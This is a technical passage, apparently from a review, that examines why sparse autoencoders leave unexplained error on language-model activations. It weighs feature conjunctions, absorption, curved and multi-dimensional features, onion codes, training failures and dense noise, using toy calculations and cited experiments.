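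So many latents in wide SAEs seem to be partly combinations of broader features. The 45% of the variance that the second SAE missed could be its own error or something specific to each latent, such as a direction for Einstein that is not a sum of the others. Neither possibility contradicts the full claim. An activation built from features that combine by addition is still a sparse sum of single-meaning directions, and the SAE has only grouped the terms differently.

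Conjunctions of this kind would help explain why the error falls when more latents can be active. They are less convincing as the main cause of the floor, which barely falls in the GPT-4 fit when the SAE can use more latents.

### Conjunctions that do not add

A combination of features could also carry meaning that the individual features do not. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". If the network adds an extra vector for each such pair, a flat dictionary also needs a latent for each pair. Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs, so this structure could leave an error that no practical dictionary width would remove.

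Claflin tested the idea on layer 16 of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B by training a second model to predict the SAE error from the values of the SAE's 50,000 latents. The second model had a linear part, which adds a fixed vector for each active latent, and an interaction part, which depends on products of pairs of latent values. Together, the two parts reduced the error by 23%, but the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the interaction part 4.5%. If the reduction divides in the same way, the interaction part removed about 1% of the SAE error.

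The linear part adds a fixed vector whenever a latent is active. This is the same as changing that latent's direction, so the result is still a sparse sum and not evidence of a new kind of structure. Claflin also trained the SAE and the correction together and measured how much the reconstruction disturbed the language model's predictions. The interaction part alone reduced this disturbance by 8.6%, and the linear part alone by 50.9%. Using both reduced it by 51.9%, so the interactions added little to the linear part.

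This is weak evidence that pairwise interactions are a small part of the error. The experiment used one layer and only 5 million training tokens, and its compressed description of the pairs might miss interactions specific to a few rare features.

### Hierarchies and absorption

Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general feature, arises when features form a hierarchy. For example, the feature for the word "short" always occurs with the feature for starting with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) shows why SAE training favors merging two such features.

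Let "starts with S" have the direction (1, 0) and "short" the direction (0, 1). The word "short" then gives the activation (1, 1), and other words that start with S give (1, 0). A faithful SAE measures the two entries, x₁ and x₂, separately and uses the two true directions. In an SAE with absorption, the general latent ("starts with S") instead computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the specific latent ("short") has the direction (1, 1).

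| Input | Activation | Latent values, faithful | Latent values, absorbed | Reconstruction by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | (1, 0) |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (1, 1) |
| Any other word | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the second uses one fewer latent on "short" because the "starts with S" latent does not activate. If "short" occurs on 5% of inputs and other S-words on 20%, the average sum of the latent values falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so a penalty on that sum favors absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction, while the reconstruction stays exact.

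Absorption also occurred in trained SAEs. With four artificial features that occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption was weaker but still present when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. It also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on latent values.

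In one case from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which activated a separate latent. The direction of the "short" latent overlapped only slightly with the direction a linear probe found for "starts with S". But the latent activated about five times as strongly as the general one normally does, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing that direction from the "short" latent eliminated nearly all of its effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

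Absorption therefore makes latents unreliable without adding to the error, and may reduce it. If an SAE can use only 32 latents, merging two features frees a latent for something else. The exception is when the general feature's strength varies. The specific latent carries a fixed proportion of the general direction, so it adds too much of that direction when the general feature is weak, and no latent can subtract the excess. In the artificial data where strengths varied, the general latent limited this error by staying weakly active.

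### Features with several dimensions

A feature may need more than one dimension even if it is present or absent as a whole. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define such features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a separate study from the one that split SAE error into parts. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift turns it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. A set of dog breeds is also reducible, because only one is present at a time. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other but are usually both nonzero.

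Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups formed circles, with the days of the week in order around one, the months around another and the years of the twentieth century around the third. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

Some models also use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. The researchers then changed only the position on the circle at the token for the starting day or month, and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Mistral also placed "very early" on a given day towards the previous day and "very late" towards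 the next, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time.

These circles are poor candidates for the missing variance, because the researchers found them in SAE reconstructions, so the SAEs had kept them. A two-dimensional feature need not cause error. Four latents pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), each with a ReLU, can reconstruct every point in the plane with at most two active. In general, 2d latents can reconstruct any d-dimensional feature exactly with at most d active. The feature uses up more of the SAE's active latents, and the latents' directions may be arbitrary, but the error is zero if L0 is high enough.

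*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers another explanation of the circles, one where each month still has a single direction. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each block of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress these lists into 1,000 dimensions and restore them. Each word was a separate entry in the input, not a point on a circle. Yet the directions for the twelve months formed a circle when projected onto the plane in which they varied most.

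The circle came from correlations between the months. January appears more often with December and February than with August, so the network gave neighbouring months overlapping directions. Overlap helped the network because a text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, and the December direction then supported the reconstruction of "Christmas". In the toy models of superposition, where features were mostly independent, overlap only caused interference. As the researchers widened the network, the month directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

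A linear decoder recovered each month in this network with an R² of 0.98. That would hardly be possible if all twelve directions lay in one plane, so the circle must be a two-dimensional projection of a higher-dimensional shape. A circle in a two-dimensional plot is therefore not enough to show that a feature is two-dimensional. An SAE with a latent for each month could reconstruct such activations with no error.

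But correlations cannot explain every circle. The same study trained networks on modular addition and on the relative positions of American cities, using data in which no two inputs were correlated. The networks still formed a circle and a map, because their calculations required sines, cosines and coordinates. In these cases, the network represents a few continuous quantities, each with its own direction, and plotting them together produces the shape.

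Evidence from language models is mixed. Mistral uses the circle for calendar arithmetic, which suggests that the circle represents a quantity the model computes with. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, about as many as it would get by guessing, so its circles fit the correlation account better. Both accounts can explain why "very late on Monday" falls between Monday and Tuesday, since adding a weak Tuesday direction to a strong Monday direction would also move the point towards Tuesday.

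### How much error does a curve leave?

A curve is hardest for an SAE when only one latent may be active on it. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and n latents point in evenly spaced directions around it. The SAE uses the nearest one, scaled to fit as well as possible. If the angle between the activation and that direction is θ, the squared error is sin²θ. The angle is equally likely to be anything from 0 to π/n, so the average is

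mean error = ½ × (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)) ≈ 3.3/n²

The squared length of the activation is 1, so this is also the FVU.

| Latents on the circle | Error, one active | Error, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 0 |

The error quickly becomes negligible, and a second active latent removes it, because every point on the circle is a positive combination of its two nearest directions. Curvature alone therefore doesn't keep the error above zero.

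Dimension is a bigger obstacle than curvature. Going from 8 latents to 32 makes the spacing four times finer and the error 16 times smaller. On a curved surface with D dimensions, the spacing must become finer in every dimension, so the same improvement takes about 4ᴰ times as many latents. That is a factor of 16 for a surface like a sphere's, and about a million for a ten-dimensional one. Using more active latents would also help, but if only 32 can be active at once, a feature that needs 20 dimensions would take up most of them.

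With one active latent, the error on such a surface falls as n^(−2/D). The rates at which the fitted scaling curves approach their floors correspond to surfaces of about 4 dimensions for the Llama fit, 6 for the Gemma fit and 12 for the GPT-4 fit with 32 active latents. High-dimensional curved structure could therefore make the error fall as slowly as it does in practice, but rare features can produce the same rates, so the fits don't show that such surfaces exist.

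The earlier worry was that curved features might use up the dictionary. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, this happens if the error on a common curved feature falls as n^(−β) and β is smaller than α, the corresponding exponent for the error from rare features. For the circle above, β is 2, far larger than any plausible α. If β = 2/D for a surface with D dimensions, only surfaces with more than four dimensions would be a problem at the α of 0.5 that they used in their simulation. At the α of 0.084 that matches the Gemma curve, the threshold is about 24 dimensions.

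Michaud and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial shapes. On a circle of fixed radius, the SAE's total loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens. When the radius also varied, the loss stopped improving at a smaller number of latents, and the SAE did not cover the shape finely. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, which seems to reflect how strongly the feature is present. If that is typical, curved features may need few latents.

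### Curves in large language models

The best-studied curve in a large model represents a character count. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the position within those six dimensions, the model broke the line in a different place.

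A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would have suggested that the model represents the count along one straight direction. The model instead represents it along a curve, which separates nearby counts better than a straight line would and needs far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own dimension.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these latents responded to the character count, each over its own range, with two or three active at a time. Together they reproduced the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near the latents' directions. This agrees with the circle calculation. The comparison used averages, though, so it doesn't show how large the error was on individual tokens.

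Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested more kinds of curve at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including ages, temperatures, colours, days and years. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) They distinguished several ways in which an SAE could represent one:

- It captures the manifold if a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains it.
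- It tiles the manifold if different latents respond to different stretches.
- In a mixture that they call dilution, many overlapping latents share the work without forming a compact group.

They trained SAEs of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and found mostly dilution. Reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents, even when there were already many more latents than dimensions in the manifold. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, so they became active once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. Different SAEs divided up the same manifold differently, but their latents together preserved its shape.

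Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SAEs preserve the geometry but split it across latents, so no single latent reveals it. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, so the study cannot show whether manifolds are responsible for what other SAEs miss. They also did not report how much of the remaining error lay in the spaces that the manifolds occupy. Measuring this would be a direct test, because if curved features caused the persistent error, it should be concentrated in those spaces on tokens where the features are present.

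### Onion codes

All the structures so far can be written as sums of parts, even if the parts are not single directions. Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger found one that is harder to describe this way in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time, to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the size of the token's contribution rather than its direction, and the researchers compared these layers of different sizes to an onion. Larger networks trained on the same task gave the positions separate directions.

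An invented example shows why this matters. Let tokens A, B and C have perpendicular directions of length 1, and let the network store the sequence A, B, C as

x = A + 0.1B + 0.01C

The sequence B, A, C would be encoded as B + 0.1A + 0.01C, which uses the same three directions. To read the sequence, a decoder must find the largest term, subtract it, and repeat. No direction stands for "B is in second place". In an ordinary linear code, making a component ten times larger makes the feature ten times stronger, but here it moves the token to another position.

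An SAE with latents for A, B and C reconstructs x exactly. If only one latent can be active, the SAE loses two of the three tokens but only 1% of the squared length. An onion code could therefore contradict the full claim while adding almost nothing to the SAE error. The evidence comes from small networks on an artificial task, and there is no comparable result for the language models in the scaling studies.

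### What counts as linear?

Whether these findings contradict the superposition hypothesis depends partly on how one defines a linear representation. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah argued that addition and scaling are the essential properties, so a feature with several dimensions can still be linear. On a circle of days, the angle would give the day, and the distance from the centre would give how strongly that day is represented. Each angle acts like a one-dimensional feature, so the circle is a continuous family of such features with no privileged members.

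Olah thought that most interpretability research could adapt to features of this kind, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if addition or scaling failed. Engels and colleagues largely agree. They call their circles linear because each lies in a small subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional features, but describe the evidence as preliminary. They found few interpretable examples beyond the circles.

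Olah's definition protects the idea of linear representation, but not the full claim as stated, which gives each feature one direction. A list of 32 directions can approximate a circle to within 0.3%, so a defender could treat the difference as small noise. But the 32 directions would then be a convenient approximation, not the network's own features.

Another defence follows from Jake Mendel's argument that the hypothesis does not cover feature geometry, such as the order of the days of the week. The circles would then show that the hypothesis is incomplete rather than false.

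None of these findings contradicts the narrow claim. They differ in what they imply for the full claim, and those implications do not depend on how much error each finding accounts for.

| Structure | Does it leave SAE error? | Bearing on the full claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions that add | Only if L0 is lower than the number of parts | None |
| Conjunctions with an extra term | Yes, until each combination has its own latent | None if the extra terms are sparse features, otherwise against it |
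| Hierarchies | Little or none, and absorption may reduce it | None, but latents are unreliable guides to features |
| Circles made of overlapping single directions | None, given the right latents | None |
| Features that need several dimensions | None if enough latents can be active | Against the requirement of one direction per feature |
| Curved features | Yes at low L0, but it shrinks with width, very slowly in many dimensions | Against the same requirement |
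| Onion codes | Possibly almost none | Against the requirement that scaling changes only strength |

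## Could the autoencoder be failing to find a sparse code that exists?

Rare features and compositional structure are both possible causes in the network, but the error could instead come from the SAE. Even if activations are exact sparse sums of monosemantic directions, training may produce a dictionary or encoder that reconstructs them badly. The error would then not be evidence against the full claim.

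### Errors on activations that really are sparse sums

The most direct evidence comes from artificial data for which the full claim is true by construction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with strengths that varied around 1 and no noise. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values.

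When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained only about 67% of the variance (an FVU of 0.33). The BatchTopK SAE had a latent close to the true direction (a cosine above 0.8) for just 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves training less room to settle on another solution.

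They then gave the features unequal frequencies, ranging from about three in a million to six in a hundred. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These FVUs of 0.29 and 0.33 are as large as those of many SAEs for large language models, so an error of that size can occur even when the activations are only a sparse sum. In the earlier Bayesian example, a floor was 60% likely if the full claim was true and 90% likely if it was false, so seeing one lowered belief in the claim from 50% to 40%. If these results raise the 60% to 80%, seeing a floor lowers belief only to 47%.

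How far to raise it is uncertain, because the experiment used a single dictionary width and so doesn't show whether its large error persists as the dictionary grows. The artificial space was also unusually crowded. Suppose every active feature has strength 1 and an encoder measures the activation along each feature's true direction. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, interference adds noise of about 0.45 to every reading, and only about a third of the 20 highest readings belong to active features. With 100 of a million random features active in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 0.16, and about 97 of the 100 highest readings belong to active features. Real features vary in strength and related ones overlap more, so the real problem is harder than this second case, but probably easier than the artificial one.

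The unequal frequencies also help identify what caused the error. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most frequent, they held almost 99% of the variance, so missing rare features can't explain an FVU of 0.29. In that case, either the encoder chose the wrong latents or the recovered directions were only roughly right.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations whose features are correlated. The similarity in the table is the average cosine between each true direction and its closest latent.

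| SAE design | FVU, 20 active | FVU, 100 active | Similarity, 20 active | Similarity, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Here TopK had half the error of BatchTopK at the same L0, so learning the wrong directions can substantially increase error. But the two designs had the same error in Koriagin and colleagues' Llama experiments, which used real activations. On real activations, then, either both designs fail equally or neither fails the way BatchTopK did here.

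Other experiments also show poor recovery. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that in every run, at most 3.6% of the true features had their own latent with a cosine similarity to the feature above 0.95. The paper treats this as a gap between what sparse coding can recover in principle and what SAE training recovers in practice.

### Shrinkage and dead latents

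The oldest known fault of SAEs is shrinkage, which comes from the penalty on the total of the latent values (the L1 penalty). Take one latent whose direction has length 1 and matches a feature of strength a. The loss for a latent value z is

(a − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE represents a feature of strength 5 as 4.5, and drops a feature of strength 0.4 altogether.

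*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) removed the problem by splitting the encoder's work between two parts. One part selects which latents are active, the other estimates their values, and the penalty applies only to the first. The reconstructions were no longer too short. At many of the sites tested, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well.

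Correcting the latent values accounts for only a small part of this gain. On a one-layer language model, the researchers froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a scale and an offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated SAE, so the penalty must also have led training to worse directions.

However, shrinkage is a poor explanation for the error floors. The SAEs that produced them used TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU, none of which requires an L1 penalty. Gemma Scope reconstructions are 10% shorter than the original activations, but even if shrinkage caused all of that shortfall, it would account for an error of only 1% of the activations' squared length.

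Dead latents waste part of the dictionary, and they were a serious problem in the largest Claude SAE. They should add only modestly to the error, though, because width has little effect at that scale. On the curve fitted to Gemma 2 9B, losing two thirds of a million latents would raise the FVU from about 0.22 to 0.23. Error also remains when almost no latents are dead. Korznikov and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of latents were dead in their fully trained SAEs, yet the SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B left 15% of the variance unexplained with 160 latents active.

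### What a one-step encoder misses

An SAE's encoder computes all the latent values in one step, while sparse coding searches for a good combination for each activation. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. Three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). Their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so the activation is approximately (0.17, 0.30).

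An encoder that measures the activation along the three true directions gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the ReLU sets the −0.3 to zero. The reconstruction is (0, 0.30), which misses a quarter of the activation's squared length even though every direction in the dictionary is correct. A search would find that 0.4 times the first direction plus 0.2 times the second gives the activation exactly. All three strengths, including the third direction's zero, would still be 0.3 too low, but the reconstruction is exact because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. A better encoder would therefore remove the error in this case without recovering the features.

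Cui and colleagues study a simplified SAE without offsets that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They prove that when features form regular shapes like this triangle, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss, yet the encoder still gets the features' values wrong. They prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost no activation contains more than one feature. Activations in language models probably contain many features, so this guarantee does not cover them.

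The amortisation gap is the difference between the best sparse code and the one a trained encoder returns. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard SAE encoder must have this gap whenever features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, even when compressed sensing guarantees that the problem has a solution. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent, but for activations with M dimensions, these sums can vary in only M independent ways, however many latents there are. It then applies an activation function to each sum separately, which cannot produce every possible sparse code.

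The proof shows that the gap is not zero but does not give its size, and it covers all possible sparse inputs rather than those a network typically produces. To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When both the dictionary and the latent values had to be learned, sparse coding matched the true feature strengths more than 10% better than an SAE and learned a dictionary that was about 10% better, but its reconstruction error at a given L0 was only slightly lower. In that experiment, the encoder's weakness affected feature identification more than reconstruction.

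They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small. A standard ReLU SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 with an average of 36 active latents. An SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder had an error of 0.055 with 31 active, even though 22% of its latents were dead, compared with 11% for the standard SAE. The extra layer therefore removed about a tenth of the error. The comparison did not include TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, and the difference may be larger or smaller for them.

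### Too few active latents

An SAE can also fail because its designers allow it too few active latents, as in the earlier example of 40 features and 32 latents. The error can be much larger than in that example. If an input has 150 equally strong, perpendicular features and the SAE allows only 60 active latents, even a perfect dictionary and encoder leave out 90 features, and the FVU is about 0.6.

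SAEs with about 60 active latents do much better than that on real activations, so real features must differ in strength or the latents must combine several of them. If the strongest of the 150 features has a squared strength of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, the loss is 27% with 32 active latents, 16% with 60 and 3% with 128. This decline is much steeper than in the GPT-4 fit, where the floor falls only from 0.20 to 0.18 between 32 and 128 active latents. A low L0 could explain such a flat floor only if activations contained very many weak features, and then it would be doubtful that the activations were sparse at all.

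*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a low L0 also damages the dictionary. To see why, suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. Of the inputs that contain either feature, half contain both, a quarter contain only the first, and a quarter contain only the second. If the latents match the true directions, the squared error is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Tilting each latent 30 degrees towards the other feature makes the error 0.13 when both are present and 0.25 when only one is, an average of 0.19. Minimizing the error will therefore produce tilted latents, although neither represents a single feature.

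Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 limited to 5, an SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. They prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training will not settle on it from any starting point. Raising L0 later did not fully fix this. An SAE that started with an L0 of 2 and ended at the correct 11 still had many wrong latents, while one that started at 20 recovered the true features.

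They estimated the right L0 for real networks by measuring how much the latents' directions overlap, which increases when latents mix features. For layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built from a few latents also worked best near an L0 of 200. The estimate is rough, because in Gemma the overlap changed little over a wide range of higher L0 values. It still suggests that the SAEs behind the fitted floors were too sparse, since most had between 32 and 60 active latents, but those SAEs were for other models.

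Raising L0 towards the suggested value reduces the error but leaves much of it. The Gemma 2 2B SAEs with an FVU of 0.15 had 160 active latents, at a layer where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the best value at about 200 or somewhat higher. Similar SAEs for Llama 3 8B, also with 160 active latents, had an FVU of about 0.20.

When L0 is low, latents that mix true features reconstruct better than the true ones do at the same L0. This complicates the argument from error, because an autoencoder can learn the wrong features without its error rising. A training method that found the true dictionary would therefore look worse on the usual plots of error against L0.

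### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If training reliably found the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They paired latents across SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131 thousand latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in no other.

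Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while wider dictionaries and higher L0 reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima. On real activations, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did, although TopK SAEs recovered features best on artificial data.

The disagreement matters less for the error than these figures suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Under a looser test that compared only decoder directions, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The ones that rarely reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them barely changed the explained variance,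 even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

The unstable latents also lay in much the same part of the activation space from run to run. Different SAEs seem to divide this region differently, as they could with a feature that needs several dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues then built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across seeds and briefly trained these SAEs. They explained slightly less variance than the originals. If each run had missed a different set of important features, combining runs should have reduced the error. The variation across seeds therefore shows that training does not find a unique dictionary, but it does not show that a much better one exists.

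### When does theory guarantee recovery?

If the directions are known, a classical theorem by Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, guarantees that a sparse code is unique when the number of active features k satisfies

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound puts μ at no less than about 0.016, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features. If activations contain 200, it doesn't apply.

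Recovery can still be possible when this condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the artificial data with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, it guarantees recovery for hardly more than one active feature, yet the TopK SAE found almost all the directions with 20 active. Later results that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite show only that the true dictionary is a local optimum, but they allow on the order of 1/μ² active features. For the million directions, that is about 4,000, up to an unspecified constant factor.

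Such results are about sparse coding, and it is unclear how far they apply to SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers don't know whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet the theory's conditions, and argues that the usual encoder is probably too simple to return the codes the theory describes. In earlier work, a network needed a special recurrent design to predict the codes well, even when the dictionary was known and the network had correct codes to learn from. Korznikov and colleagues write that finding the best dictionary is computationally intractable in the worst case.

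*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet and uses them to explain absorption, dense latents and regular patterns in the error. If that is right, some apparent training failures result from the objective and would remain even with perfect optimisation.

### A stronger encoder on the same dictionary

The main evidence against blaming the SAE comes from an experiment by Engels and colleagues. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that used the same number of active latents on each activation as the original encoder. This lowered the FVU of Gemma SAEs by only 3 to 5%. The nonlinear error hardly changed, and they suggest this may be because the search mostly corrected easy errors such as shrinkage.

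Gradient pursuit is approximate, so the true amortisation gap could be somewhat larger than this. But a step-by-step search over latents should have found much better combinations if they were common.

The experiment does not test the dictionary, because the search can only combine directions already in it. In the two-feature example, when one feature occurs alone, an SAE with tilted latents loses 0.25 of the squared length with any encoder that uses one latent. The dictionary and the encoder were also trained together, so training may have favoured directions that a one-step encoder can read easily. A stronger encoder added afterwards would then gain little, even if training with it from the start could have produced a much better dictionary.

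Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results on artificial data support this concern. The activations there really were sparse sums, yet a better search hardly helped a trained SAE's dictionary there either. The small gain on Gemma could therefore mean either that the activations are not sparse sums, or that they are but the SAEs have learned the wrong directions.

Testing the dictionary requires training it with a stronger encoder from the start, at the same width and L0. O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment is the nearest attempt on a language model, and an extra encoder layer removed about a tenth of the error. They also trained a dictionary with a full search for each activation, but its error was higher, at 0.070, with only about 19 latents clearly active. They had not tuned that method for the task, so the result does not show how much error a well-trained dictionary would leave.

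## Could the error be noise or dense activity?

If an SAE found every sparse feature and measured each one exactly, the remaining error would be the dense component, the part of the activation that is not a sum of a few active directions. It might be noise that doesn't affect the network's output, or interference that arises when the network computes with overlapping features. The full claim is consistent with a small amount of either, but not with dense signals that the network uses, such as a quantity present on every token and spread over hundreds of dimensions.

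### Why sparse codes miss dense signals

A sparse code can represent a dense signal that lies in one direction by keeping one latent active most of the time. A signal spread over many directions is much harder. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved a limit for activations with two parts. One is a fixed cue, such as the trace of the word "wait" in a model's written reasoning. The other is random Gaussian variation spread evenly over D dimensions. The dictionary has one latent for each dimension, all perpendicular. If only k latents can be active, the average share of the random part that they capture is at most

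(k/D) × (2 ln(2D) + 2)

Each dimension holds 1/D of the random part on average. The code keeps the k largest entries, which together hold more than k/D of it. But the gain is limited, because when D Gaussian values are squared, the largest averages at most 2 ln(2D) + 2 times a typical one. So k must grow almost in proportion to D to capture a constant fraction of the signal. The cue needs only one latent, and the code keeps that latent whenever it is stronger than the k-th largest entry of the random part.

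The bound is loose, so the table also gives the average share calculated directly from the Gaussian distribution, for 32 active latents.

| Dimensions of the signal | Upper limit from the theorem | Average share captured |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 80% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 20% |
| 4,096 | 16% | 7% |

Ma and colleagues offer this as a simplified model, not a description of trained SAEs. A real dictionary has many more latents than dimensions, so some combination of latents may fit a random vector better than the values in the table.

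### What noise does to the scaling curve

To measure how much a wider dictionary helps with pure noise, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active latents on random Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as width^(−0.04), compared with about width^(−0.26) on GPT-2's own activations. Halving the error therefore takes about 14 times the width for GPT-2 and about 33 million times for noise. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones produce the apparent floor on the error, but they say they do not fully understand the constant.

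Such a mixture could look like an error floor over the widths researchers have tried. Suppose the FVU at 16 thousand latents is 0.31, with 0.11 from structured activity and 0.20 from noise, and each part falls at the rate Gao and colleagues measured. The total is then 0.21 at one million latents, close to the 0.22 on the curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The noise has fallen only from 0.20 to 0.17, so a fitted curve would include most of it in the constant term. The noise should fall even more slowly in Gemma's larger activation space, because a few latents capture less of a signal with more dimensions.

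Noise would also explain why the GPT-4 floor falls as the number of active latents (k) rises, which rare features do not readily explain. In 4,096 dimensions, raising k from 32 to 128 lets an SAE capture 20% of a Gaussian signal instead of 7%. If the floor were noise and stood at 0.20 with k = 32, it would drop to about 0.17 with k = 128, and the GPT-4 fit gives 0.18. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's activations and an SAE would use many of the extra latents for features.

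Evenly spread noise could reproduce the split between linear and nonlinear error. The earlier formula for evenly spread missing features also applies to noise, so if noise makes up a share q of the variance, q(1 − q) counts as nonlinear error. If q is 0.186, the fitted floor for layer 20, the nonlinear part is 0.15 and the linear part is 0.03, close to the 0.155 and 0.03 estimated from the real SAEs.

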